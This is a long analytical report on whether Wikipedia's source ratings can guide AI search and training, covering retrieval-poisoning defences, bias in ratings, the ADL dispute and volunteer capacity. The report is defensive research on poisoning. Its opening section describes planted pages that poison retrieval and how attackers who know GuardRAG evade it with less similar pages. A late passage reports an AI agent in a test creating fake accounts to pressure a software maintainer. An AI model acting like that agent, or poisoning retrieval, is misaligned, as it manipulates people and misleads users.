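| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

With five planted pages, ReliabilityRAG did worse than no defence for GPT-4o. Its proof allows at most two planted pages in ten, so it doesn't cover this case. If half of the results agree on a false claim, the largest consistent set may well be the pages that repeat it.

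GuardRAG treats close agreement as suspicious. It removes near-identical pages, sorts the rest into clusters by meaning and scores each cluster:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of pages + 1) ÷ average distance from the cluster's centre

It then deletes the highest-scoring cluster that has at least three pages. Planted pages tend to form tight clusters because they support the same answer. Jiao and colleagues examined 900 attacks, and in 896 of them the planted pages were closer to one another than to the honest pages.

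Honest pages can also agree closely. When the researchers filled the results with correct passages in different wording, GuardRAG deleted an average of 3.6 pages per question, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Attackers who knew how the defence worked could also write pages that were less alike. They succeeded on 23% of questions, down from 77% without the defence but still far more than ordinary attackers did.

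*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with the same difficulty. The detector finds the words in each page that most influence the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several pages. At a balanced setting, it raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary searches. The rate was 39% on 17 sets of results in which at least three honest pages supported the correct answer.

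ReliabilityRAG treats agreement among retrieved pages as a reason for trust, while GuardRAG and Chen's detector treat it as a warning. Either can be right, depending on whether the pages are independent sources for the answer, which is often impossible to tell from their text alone.

### Counting one operator once

When six accounts support one side of an argument, Wikipedia's editors look for evidence that one person runs all six. A search system could look for similar evidence about websites and count all of one operator's sites as a single source.

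| Shared feature | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or lightly reworded text | One site copied the other, or both copied a third | Both subscribe to the same news agency |
| Page template, code or image files | The same developer built the sites | Many sites use the same free template |
| Registration date and registrar | One person bought the domains together | Large registrars sell many domains every day |
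| Server, contact address or advertising account | The same people control the sites | Unrelated customers share a hosting company's server |
| Named owner | One company decides what the sites publish | Newspapers in a group may have separate newsrooms |

As with accounts, one shared feature is weak evidence that sites are connected, but several unusual ones together can be convincing. The Pravda sites, for example, shared infrastructure, and the older ones carried the same web developer's logo.

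A developer has one advantage over Wikipedia's editors, which is that page code and many domain records are public. Software can therefore compare sites that nobody suspects yet without exposing editors' private data. But comparing millions of sites will produce many accidental matches, just as running a sockpuppet detector on all of Wikipedia would flag many innocent editors. A person should check a proposed group of sites before it affects many answers.

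The number of independent sources can decide the answer. Suppose a search returns seven pages about a yes-or-no claim. Five pages support it, each from a site that is right 70% of the time. Two pages reject it, each from a site that is right 80% of the time. Before reading them, the system considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a page from a site with reliability r multiplies the odds of its answer by r/(1 − r). If the system counts all seven pages separately, the odds of "yes" are

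(0.7/0.3)⁵ ÷ (0.8/0.2)² = 69.2 ÷ 16 ≈ 4.3

So "yes" wins by about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. Now suppose the five pages are copies from one operator. They are one piece of evidence, and the odds become

(0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.8/0.2)² = 2.33 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.146

The odds are now about 6.9 to 1 in favor of "no", a probability of 87%. The ratings haven't changed, so even with perfectly accurate ratings, the system would have given the wrong answer if it had counted the copies separately.

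Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, a mistake by one source doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Exact copies break this assumption completely, because they are either all right or all wrong. The two opposing pages would break it too if both relied on the same press release. They would then also count as one source, and "no" would win by only 1.7 to 1.

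Many real cases lie in between, such as when five writers share one source but two of them make extra phone calls. With these ratings, "yes" wins only if the five pages are worth more than about 3.3 independent ones, so the system doesn't need an exact count.

The 70% figure is also an assumption, since Wikipedia's ratings don't include probabilities. An average can also hide selective lying. A propaganda site may copy accurate football results and publish falsehoods mainly about a war, so a developer would need separate figures for different subjects, much as Wikipedia has separate ratings for Anadolu Agency.

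The software should merge copies before the model reads them, because repetition can sway models. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models abandoned the government's table when the researchers showed the opposing table twice, even if both copies came from the same social media account. When the researchers instead showed the opposing table once, under the names of two different accounts, the models still favoured the government. Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

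Merging also seems safer than deleting. When Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages, GuardRAG mostly removed the extra copies and kept the highest-ranked one, and accuracy stayed at 90%. Accuracy fell to 72% when it deleted whole clusters of reworded passages. These results concern similar text, and neither Jiao's team nor Shen's tested grouping by operator.

The greatest risk is merging honest publishers by mistake. Hundreds of newspapers print the same reports from agencies such as Agence France-Presse. When a claim appears only in the agency's report, counting the newspapers as one source is correct, because they all depend on the same reporter. But software that treated shared text as proof of common ownership would also merge the newspapers' own investigations. If the five pages in the example came from five reporters who had each checked the claim, 4.3 to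 1 for "yes" would be right, and merging the pages would produce the wrong answer with even more confidence.

The software therefore needs to group sites by operator and passages by origin, such as a shared agency report. An operator group applies to everything its sites publish, while an origin group applies only to the claims in its passages. An agency credit at the top of an article is a good clue to its origin, although some newspapers add their own reporting below it.

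Grouping should also never improve a site's rating. The Social Design Agency's planned clone of Wikipedia would share most of its text with the original. If the software grouped the two sites and gave both Wikipedia's rating, the passages that the agency's staff had added would be rated as highly as Wikipedia's own text.

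## Whether the ratings measure accuracy or politics

Grouping sites by operator corrects the number of sources a system counts, but each source's weight still comes from its rating. If editors' politics influence the ratings, those politics will also influence any model that uses the ratings.

### Counting the low ratings

Critics charge that Wikipedia's editors give low ratings to right-leaning outlets more often than to left-leaning ones. The Wikipedian's blog post *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025) defends the ratings but concedes that the charge "isn't entirely baseless". Reason, a libertarian magazine that the editors rate as generally reliable, agrees in *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* that far more right-wing than left-wing sources have questionable ratings.

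The most quoted count comes from the Media Research Center, a conservative American watchdog. In February 2025 it compared Wikipedia's ratings with the political leanings assigned by AllSides, a company that rates media bias. According to AllSides, the Center found that no outlet listed as "Lean Right" or "Right" had Wikipedia's top rating. The Washington Examiner reported that editors had blocked only 16% of the liberal sites. The Center has a stake in the findings because Wikipedia's editors deprecated it as a source after a request for comment in 2020.

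The result depends on which outlets count as right-leaning. The Wikipedian names several that editors consider reliable, including The Wall Street Journal, The Telegraph and the defunct Weekly Standard. Some of these have conservative opinion pages but independent newsrooms, so "right-leaning" may not describe the whole outlet.

Counts of "blocked" sites also combine sites faulted for different reasons. The list collected in March 2023 for *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) had 184 generally reliable domains, 137 without consensus, 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated and 569 blacklisted. Nearly half were blacklisted, and editors blacklist sites mostly for spam.

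Most academic studies have not measured the ratings themselves. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets that Wikipedia cites, though Johnson and colleagues point out that researchers could assign a political score to only 16.6% of all citations. A 2024 analysis by David Rozado, summarised in AllSides' *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, found that Wikipedia tends to associate left-leaning news organisations with more positive sentiment than right-leaning ones. This makes it more plausible that editors' attitudes affect their ratings, but the evidence concerns the wording of articles, not the ratings.

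### Biased editors or less accurate outlets

Either editors judge right-leaning outlets more harshly, or those outlets make more errors. Both could be true. In principle, a researcher could separate the two by fitting an equation to many outlets:

rating = a + b × error rate + c × political leaning

If c is close to zero, two outlets with the same error rate get the same rating whatever their politics. If c is large, politics (or something that goes with it, such as a reluctance to publish corrections) affects the rating separately from errors. The counts above don't include error rates, so we can't use them to tell a large c from a real difference in accuracy.

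The Wikipedian defends the low ratings by listing the stories behind them. Breitbart, for example, falsely reported that the economist Paul Krugman had filed for bankruptcy, and linked the politician Chuck Hagel to a group called "Friends of Hamas" that did not exist. These errors are serious, but listing them doesn't show how often an outlet is wrong. Wikipedia also has pages on the failures of The New York Times and CNN, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many stories each outlet published and how often it corrected them.

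*Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* provides slight, indirect evidence against the idea that editors hold right-leaning outlets to a higher standard. If they did, the right-leaning outlets they still cite should be unusually reliable, because only the best would have passed, but the study found no clear relationship between an outlet's reliability and its leaning. There could still be a double standard, because the averages can match if right-leaning outlets cluster just above a high minimum while left-leaning ones are spread out above a low one. The reliability scores also covered only 10.4% of citations, according to Johnson and colleagues.

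A better test would take random articles from each outlet, remove the outlet's name, and have people of different political views check the claims. Removing the name can change a judgment. In a blind AllSides survey in July 2025, 623 Americans rated The Epoch Times' news as centrist. AllSides' own reviewers later rated it "Lean Right", though close to the centre. They found little explicit bias in the writing but noticed patterns in which stories the outlet chose and what it left out. A blind check of single articles would miss those patterns, so it would measure accuracy better than balance.

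A debate about CBS News may provide another test. In June 2026, Wikipedia editors began discussing whether the network was still reliable under Bari Weiss, its new head of news. The Wikipedia Flood (2026), a blog openly hostile to Wikipedia's coverage of Israel, treats this as proof of bias, because the concern began with an anchor's remark that the press had relied too much on academics and elites. But the administrator it quotes wrote that editors should wait to see the network's actual reporting. The discussion was unresolved in early August. If editors lower the rating while CBS's error rate stays the same, critics will have a much stronger case for bias than they can make by counting outlets.

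### When rating organisations agree

Another way to check Wikipedia's ratings is to compare them with other people's ratings. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that the experts generally agreed on which news sites were better. They filled in missing ratings statistically and combined the sets using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures most of their shared variation. Some of the filtering and retrieval studies use the resulting scores, which cover 11,520 domains.

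Agreement among the experts could mean that they are all measuring accuracy or that they share an outlook. Combining their ratings reduces the errors that differ between raters but not the errors they share. Suppose six raters all estimate accuracy perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1 and then subtract 0.1 from the score of every right-leaning outlet. Their ratings would match exactly, but their average would be 0.1 too low for those outlets.

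Raters may also borrow from one another. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine ratings of whole domains with ratings of individual web pages, which ties the scores more closely to checked claims. But their largest source list covers 11,519 domains, one fewer than Lin's, and is probably the same dataset. If so, the two would agree partly because they share data.

D'Ignazi and colleagues found that Wikipedia's list corresponds only loosely with an index of unreliable news sites based on Media Bias/Fact Check. This doesn't show which of the two is wrong, or that politics explains the gap. Wikipedia's editors also consider spam and how easily a source can be replaced when they rate it, and neither factor measures how often a news site is wrong.

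According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Media Bias/Fact Check's factual score weights failed fact checks at 40%, sourcing at 25%, transparency at 25% and one-sidedness at 10%. An outlet that never failed a fact check could therefore lose points for being partisan. Failed checks are a better measure of accuracy, but they depend on which stories fact-checkers choose to examine, so an outlet they watch closely will fail more often than an equally careless one they ignore.

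The political labels are disputed too. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) questions whether a large institution's politics can be reduced to a point on one line. It traces the idea of rating media bias partly to a campaign against the "liberal media" by American conservatives, including the group Accuracy in Media, founded in 1969. That origin doesn't make the ratings useless, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into studies that use them to test Wikipedia for bias.

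### The decision on the Anti-Defamation League

Accuracy and politics can be hard to separate even for a single source. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish civil rights organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremist groups. In 2020, Wikipedia editors rated it generally reliable but noted that some of them considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. On 7 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, an editor opened a new request for comment about the ADL on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, and divided it by subject because the answers might differ.

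The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* describes the result. After more than 650 comments, the ADL got three ratings:

| Subject | Rating |
|---|---|
| The Israeli-Palestinian conflict | Generally unreliable |
| Antisemitism, where Israel and Zionism are not involved | Unclear, though the closers thought it could "roughly be taken as reliable" |
| Other topics, such as American extremist groups | Generally reliable |

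Some newspapers incorrectly called this a ban or put the ADL in the same category as the National Enquirer, which is deprecated. More than 1,200 Wikipedia articles cited the ADL at the time.

The editors' main complaint was that the ADL treats criticism of Israel as antisemitism. A fact-checker can establish what protesters chanted, but whether the chant was antisemitic may depend on a definition that scholars and Jewish organisations dispute. According to The Forward, Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, argued that people should listen to Jews about antisemitism as they listen to Black people about racism. His argument is about who should define the word, which can't be settled by counting errors. James Loeffler, a professor of Jewish studies, made a criticism more closely related to accuracy. He told USA Today that the ADL's leaders were less disciplined than its researchers,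 which raised questions about its rigour.

Some of the editors had strong opinions as well. Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) reports that one editor, who posted more than 60 comments against the ADL, had called Israel a racist, apartheid state. This is a reason to read that editor's arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Jewish groups asked the Wikimedia Foundation to override the decision, and it refused.

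### What the arbitrators found

In January 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned eight editors from editing about Israel and Palestine. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) counts six on the anti-Israel side and two on the pro-Israel side. The committee also created a restriction that can be placed on individual editors, limiting them to making no more than a third of their edits on the subject in any 30-day period.

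The committee judges behaviour and does not decide what articles should say. The misconduct included insulting other editors, repeatedly reversing their edits and misrepresenting sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. Greenblatt welcomed the bans, although the ruling did not mention the ADL.

The ADL says five of the banned editors had campaigned against its credibility. It therefore has a reasonable case for asking editors to review the 2024 decision. A new closer could reread the discussion without those five editors' comments and see whether the remaining arguments support the same ratings.

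The committee has found improper recruiting on both sides. In an early 2024 motion, recorded in Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* (2024), it said that at least one banned editor had been canvassing since October 2023 to promote a pro-Israel point of view. In April 2025 it banned two editors from the whole site for off-site misconduct after reviewing a 244-page dossier about a chat channel run by the group Tech for Palestine, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025).

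### The ADL's reports on coordinated editing

A month before those two bans, the ADL's *Editing for Hate* made a much broader accusation. It alleged that at least 30 editors worked together to play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism and emphasise criticism of Israel. The ADL's researchers compared these editors with three other groups of 30. The most useful comparison is with the most active editors of the article on the Israel–Hamas war, because they worked on similar subjects.

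| Measure | 30 suspected editors | 30 editors of the war article |
|---|---|---|
| Messages mentioning another member, past 12 months | 1,012 | 234 |
| Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, past 10 years | 71,855 | 45,925 |
| The same, past 12 months | 19,605 | 16,063 |
| Agreement in votes on keeping or deleting articles | 90% | 68% |

The figures on timing are weak evidence. The ADL picked its 30 suspects by looking for editors whose changes came close together, so that pattern is expected among them. The suspects also made more than twice as many edits as the other groups, but only about 1.6 times as many closely timed edits as the editors of the war article. Closely timed edits were therefore a smaller share of the suspects' work than of those editors' work.

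The messages and votes are stronger signs of coordination, but the editors posted the messages on public pages, where Wikipedia wants them to discuss their work, and shared opinions could explain the votes. The ADL thinks the group "likely" coordinated elsewhere, but it offers only statistics, with no private messages like the ones in the Tech for Palestine dossier.

The Wikimedia Foundation said the report contained "unsupported and problematic claims" and that the ADL had not asked it for information, ABC 17 News reported. A scholar whose research the ADL cited also objected in The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?*. She had co-written a study of Holocaust distortion by about half a dozen editors of Wikipedia articles on Poland, and said the study could not support conclusions about the whole site. She also checked one of the ADL's examples, the deletion of a line about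 groups that seek Israel's destruction. Other editors had reworded the line and restored it two days later. In her view, the ADL needed to show that articles contradict peer-reviewed scholarship but had not done so.

The ADL published a follow-up report, *Damage Done* (2026), in October 2026. According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the report found that the coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%, but that 19 accounts, eight from the original group and 11 new, were still slanting articles, though more subtly. On six prominent articles, 91% of the work of one editor banned from the site was still in place.

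The 91% survival figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how much of an ordinary editor's work survives on the same pages. Wikimedia Enterprise treats survival as a sign that text is trustworthy, while the ADL treats it as a sign of neglect. The ADL also reports that the 11 new accounts had made the latest edit on about six in ten of 229 articles, but the latest edit may only fix a comma, so this doesn't show who wrote the text.

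The ADL's complaint that nobody systematically reviewed the banned editors' work is stronger. Banning an editor for misrepresenting sources stops future edits but leaves any existing misrepresentations in the articles. Other editors could check the banned editors' citations against the original documents without deciding who is right about the conflict.

All the parties have something at stake. The ADL is accusing some of the people who lowered its rating, and the Foundation is defending its own site. The scholar is protecting her research from what she considers misuse, and she strongly criticises the ADL's advocacy for Israel. The House Oversight Committee (2025) has also become involved, citing the ADL's report when it asked the Foundation how it deals with manipulation.

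### One score for a whole publisher

A developer who copies Wikipedia's list has to decide how to treat a source like the ADL, whose website has three ratings depending on the subject. Applying the lowest rating to the whole site would remove its research on American extremist groups, which editors consider reliable, while applying the highest would admit its statements on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict without any warning. To use all three ratings, the developer would have to classify each page by subject, and a page about antisemitism at a protest over Gaza could reasonably fit more than one.

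The same problem affects publishers with a single rating. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles, of which 50 are about one war. If 60% of the war articles and 96% of the others are accurate, then about 94% of all its articles are accurate. A high rating would suit the newspaper as a whole but be badly misleading about its war coverage.

Editors can deal with such cases because they look at each citation, but software that filters a training corpus may apply the same rating to millions of pages without anyone reading them.

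A political slant in the ratings could also affect the scores of unrated publishers. A developer might train a classifier on the text of high-rated and low-rated sites and use it to score the rest of the web. If most of the low-rated political sites are right-wing, the classifier could treat certain opinions about immigration as a sign of inaccuracy. D'Ignazi and colleagues avoided learning from political language by predicting ratings from edit records, such as how long citations to a site survive. But editors delete citations partly because of the ratings, so the predictions may just repeat the editors' judgments.

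ADL recommends that AI companies leave out Wikipedia's articles on contentious topics, and any article with a tag that says its neutrality is disputed, unless they can verify the content. A tag at least applies to a particular article. But if developers excluded every tagged article, anyone who disliked an accurate article would have a reason to dispute its neutrality.

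## Whether volunteers can keep up

Even perfectly fair ratings would only help a developer with publishers that someone has rated. Wikipedia's editors have rated about 1,200 web domains, and a single propaganda network can add more than a hundred new domains within a few years.

### Rated domains and the rest of the web

In 2023, D'Ignazi and colleagues collected English Wikipedia's source ratings and counted the domains that Wikipedia articles had cited. They used articles on climate change and COVID-19, and samples of articles on biology, history and the media, in every language they could find. The articles' complete edit histories contained links to 376,566 domains, of which editors had rated at most about one in 316. Articles on other subjects would add more unrated domains.

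A web crawl contains far more pages than Wikipedia cites. Suppose each rated domain had 40,000 pages in a Common Crawl release, roughly what DFRLab found for Pravda's English site. The whole list would then cover about 48 million of the release's two billion pages, or 2.4%. The true share could be several times higher or lower, because big newspapers have far more pages and small spam sites far fewer, but most pages would still have no rating.

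The gap exists partly because editors rate only the sources they repeatedly argue about. In a November 2020 thread in *Archive 319* of Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, one editor asked whether the sports network ESPN should have an entry, since people mentioned it so often. Another replied that they mostly mentioned it as an example of a source everyone trusts. A new propaganda site also stays unlisted until editors have cited it and argued about it, but a chatbot can retrieve its pages on the day it launches.

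Other lists also seem to be slow to add new sites. In *CRED-1*, the merged list of 2,672 mostly unreliable domains, the median domain was 14 years old. The paper takes this as a sign that many misinformation sites are long established. But one of the two lists it merges dates from 2016, and raters need time to notice a site. The merged list would therefore contain mostly old domains even if most new misinformation came from new domains.

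The overlap between those two lists gives a rough idea of how many sites both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If the first list has n₁ sites, the second has n₂ and m sites are on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 825 × 2,040 ÷ 193 ≈ 8,700

On this estimate, the merged list contains fewer than a third of the sites that belong on it. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Notorious sites are probably more likely to be on both, which lowers the estimated total. The lists also date from different years and use different standards, which raises it. Both consist mainly of English-language sites, so the estimate is of little use for the rest of the world.

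### Coverage in other languages

*A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper et al., 2023) looked for perennial sources lists in more than 300 language editions and, in May 2023, found them in 12. Editors had updated the ratings in only six of these that year. Of those six, the Persian list had 14 sources and the French one gave no explicit ratings, which left four lists to compare. The English list had 1,156 domains, and 22.9% of English articles cited at least one of them. The other three lists were much smaller.

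| Edition | Articles citing a domain on the English list | Articles citing a domain on the edition's own list | Domains on the edition's own list | Share of these also on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 11.6% | 5.7% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 11.5% | 10.0% | 211 | 17.5% |
| Swedish | 2.4% | 0.8% | 51 | 54.9% |

Using the English list for every language can be risky because editors in different countries disagree about sources, even though that list covers twice as many Russian articles as the Russian list does. English Wikipedia has blacklisted the Russian online newspaper Lenta.ru, while Russian and Armenian articles cite it often. Those citations may be propaganda, or they may be ordinary local news that no other source offers, and English Wikipedia's editors would have difficulty telling which. The 60 Russian ratings are too few to settle many such cases. Better coverage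 of Russian sources matters because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that AI assistants cited hostile-state sources far more often in Russian than in English.

The study also suggests that poor sources spread between editions. For each source, the researchers compared the set of articles citing it in English (A) with the set citing it in another language (B), using the Jaccard coefficient:

J = number of articles in both sets ÷ number of articles in either set

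If 100 English articles and 40 Swedish ones cite a site, and 30 subjects appear in both groups, J is 30 ÷ 110, or 0.27. Deprecated and blacklisted sources had a higher J on average than generally reliable ones. This is weaker evidence that sources spread between languages than it looks. A site about films can appear only in articles about films, so its citations will overlap more than those of The New York Times, which editors cite on almost any subject.

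Articles in 181 Wikipedia editions still cited the Daily Mail, and translation is a likely way for bad references to spread between editions. Translators had created 73% of the articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source in the Uzbek edition and 58% in the Hebrew one, but less than 5% in large editions such as German and Russian. The researchers don't report what share of all Uzbek articles are translations, so we can't tell from these figures whether translated articles have worse sources than others. The figures do suggest that when English editors remove a bad reference, copies of it may remain in editions with fewer people to find them.

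### Old ratings and small discussions

Some entries on Wikipedia's perennial sources list are old. According to a copy from June 2025, editors had last discussed the political site Occupy Democrats in 2018 and the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike in 2020. These ratings may still be right, since editors have little reason to reopen a question they agree on. An old rating is more of a problem when the publisher has changed since editors last discussed it.

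Even when editors do look again, they usually wait for evidence of errors before lowering a source's rating. In a July 2026 request for comment on CBS News under its new management, they decided that it was still generally reliable, according to The Signpost. Most thought it was too early to downgrade a network that had not published fabrications. One told The Signpost that a lower rating would require outside coverage of unreliable reporting. This standard is fair, and it counts against the accusation that editors would downgrade CBS for its politics alone. But it also means that a rating falls only after a publisher has made serious mistakes and someone else has documented them, and crawlers will have collected the pages by then.

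A rating can rest on hundreds of comments, like the Anti-Defamation League's, or on two short discussions. A developer who copies only the rating would treat both as equally certain. The developer would do better to record the date and number of participants too, and to treat old decisions made by few people as provisional.

A new volunteer project, WikiRefRel, makes lists of bad sources easier to copy. By November 2026 it had found nearly 90 of them across Wikimedia projects, and it offers the combined data as a single file. This should increase coverage, especially of academic publishers and spam. But editors may have copied entries from one list to another, so a site on five lists may not have had five independent reviews.

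### Editors and administrators

*The block log* (2025), by Ryan McGrady of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is a study of all 20 million blocks that administrators and their bots imposed on English Wikipedia in two decades. McGrady summarised it in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026). English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010, while the number of articles has grown from one million in 2006 to over seven million. The number of administrators fell from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800.

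Many of those 800 do little. English Wikipedia started 2023 with 500 active administrators and had 448 by 18 October, the fewest in more than a decade, according to *Where have all the administrators gone?* (Kolbe, Bri and HaeB, 2023). The count fell to a new low of 411 in April 2026, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier).

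This shortage probably affects the search for coordinated accounts more than the source ratings. Any editor can join a discussion about a newspaper's reliability, but only an administrator can block an account. Software that compares writing styles can't yet take over the search because it still flags too many innocent people.

The number of ordinary editors is harder to interpret. The Signpost reported in January 2026 that new registrations had fallen from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits had risen by 37%. In June it reported that English Wikipedia had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors. Both reports are consistent with a committed core of editors doing more of the work while fewer newcomers arrive to replace them.

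*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of 284 Wikipedias, found that since 2018 the number of administrators had grown or held steady in more than half of them, but had declined in about two-thirds of the highly active ones. In April 2026, Serbian Wikipedia had ten active administrators for over 704,000 articles, or about 70,000 articles each, compared with about 17,000 on English Wikipedia. This ratio is a crude measure of workload because most articles need little attention, but if a few of the ten resigned, Serbian Wikipedia would lose much of its capacity to block accounts.

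Volunteers may also disappear when readers need them most. *How Can Wikipedians Overcome Leadership Succession Crises?* (Matias, 2026) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, views of Ukrainian Wikipedia rose by millions while the number of contributors fell by half within weeks. Editors lost power and internet access, helped neighbours escape or joined the fighting. One librarian edited from a bomb shelter in Kharkiv. Links to the Pravda network's sites were multiplying on Wikipedia in the same period.

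McGrady's block records show that administrators now use bots to block proxies, services that hide a user's internet address, before anyone misuses them. One such bot has made more blocks than any other account. Among other blocks, the share for vandalism fell from a majority in the early years to about a quarter, while blocks for advertising and sockpuppetry rose. Blocks have also become longer, and administrators more often give a general reason such as "disruption".

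McGrady sees the vaguer reasons for blocks as a possible sign of overwork, although he notes that administrators can pick "disruption" from a ready-made menu. Longer blocks could also reflect more persistent offenders. His clearest evidence of fragility is how unevenly administrators share the work. For many years the most active tenth of them made about 80% of the blocks. In 2024 their share fell to 37%, largely because one very active administrator changed what they did.

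All this work is voluntary, so a known problem can remain if nobody wants to deal with it. After the ADL complained that banned editors' changes to articles about Israel and Palestine were still in place, a volunteer argued in The Signpost in November 2026 that cleaning them up was not his job, probably not other editors' job, and not the Wikimedia Foundation's job. A company that relied on Wikipedia's judgments could pay people to review such changes, but it can't assign that work to volunteers.

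### AI-written text

Language models have made it much quicker to write a plausible article, but an editor still has to open each reference and check that it exists and supports the text. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The proposal passed with almost no opposition. According to Bluerasberry and colleagues, supporters wanted to spare volunteers the clean-up, keep out invented sources and protect editors from unfair accusations of using AI.

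The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing and accept some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance. A translated article usually keeps the original's references. English Wikipedia's software warns about any deprecated sources among them, but it has no rating for a foreign site that English editors have never discussed.

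The rule should save time when the use of AI is obvious, because an editor can object to how someone produced the text without first disproving every sentence. It will help less against someone who revises the AI's output carefully. It also applies only to English Wikipedia's own articles, so it doesn't reduce the number of AI-written websites that editors might cite.

Software agents could add to volunteers' workload by running accounts as well as writing text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. McGrady expects the spread of agents to lead to more pre-emptive blocking of proxies. That would sometimes shut out honest newcomers, including people who hide their IP address because their government punishes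 editors.

### Predicting ratings from editing histories

Software might extend the ratings to more sites by learning from what editors do with each one. D'Ignazi and colleagues calculated 52 measures for every domain, none of which requires reading any text. They include how many articles cite the domain, how long it stays and who removes it. One of the most useful, self-permanence, is calculated for each article and then averaged:

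self-permanence = days the domain has been in the article ÷ days since an editor first added it

A domain that one editor added 100 days ago and another removed 20 days later scores 0.2. Reliable sources tend to score higher. Removal by a registered rather than anonymous editor was a strong sign of an unreliable source.

The researchers trained a classifier on these measures, using the English ratings as the correct answers. They counted generally reliable domains as reliable, counted the three lowest ratings as unreliable and left out domains without consensus. They then tested the classifier on domains it had not trained on. For each of the two classes, the F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

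F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The final score is the average of the two, and random guessing would give about 0.5 when the classes are similar in size. The classifier scored 0.81 on English articles about climate change, 0.88 on COVID-19 and 0.75 on history.

Results were similar in the other languages with the most active editors, at about 0.80, and fell to about 0.65 in the middle group. They varied widely in the bottom 70% of languages. On climate change, the classifier beat random guessing in only 44% of these languages. Lack of data is one likely reason. The English classifier needed about 10,000 revisions to give stable results, while small editions averaged 3,430 on climate change and 916 on COVID-19. Training on all languages together helped the small editions considerably, but training on English alone did not.

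All these scores measure agreement with English Wikipedia's editors. A high score in Uzbek would show that the classifier could predict English ratings from Uzbek edits, but not whether it could judge an Uzbek newspaper that English editors have never heard of, which is what a developer would want it to do.

Some of the classifier's mistakes are useful. It rated ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, as reliable, although editors gave the site a low rating because anyone can upload work there. Editors often keep links to it, possibly because it offers free copies of papers that journals have already reviewed. A person reviewing the ratings could start with such mismatches between the ratings editors agreed on and the links they keep.

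The predictions are also partly circular, because low ratings lead editors to delete citations. The researchers repeated the test with edits made before July 2018, when the list was new. The classifier scored notably lower than it did with the same amount of data from the whole period. They take this as evidence that editors became better at handling sources, but part of the difference may come from editors applying the ratings that the classifier predicts. The earlier edits still gave useful predictions, about as good as those for other languages, so editors' habits contain some information that didn't come from the list. However, the method can't rate a site that no Wikipedia editor has cited.

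### Language models as raters

A language model can rate any site. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, all now old. They matched 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's "unreliable" ratings. They matched fewer of its "reliable" ratings, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of those sites unreliable.

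The models performed worst on sites of middling quality. Of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check gives "medium" credibility, GPT-4o mini rated 75% as unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. The models also wrongly rated reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. When prompted for the homepage words that had influenced their ratings, they often listed terms such as "Trump" and "deep state" for unreliable sites. A model that reacts to such words could penalise a careful conservative newspaper for the subjects it covers, or miss a propaganda site written in the dry style of a news agency.

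Newer models still struggle with unfamiliar sites. For *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (July 2026), Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi asked GPT-5.5 to rate 60 sites as low, medium or high in credibility from what it already knew. It got 55.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Half of the sites had appeared after the release of Llama 3.3, the model used in the researchers' own system, and the rest were established. GPT-5.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 and may have known some of the new sites too, so it could do worse on sites it doesn't know.

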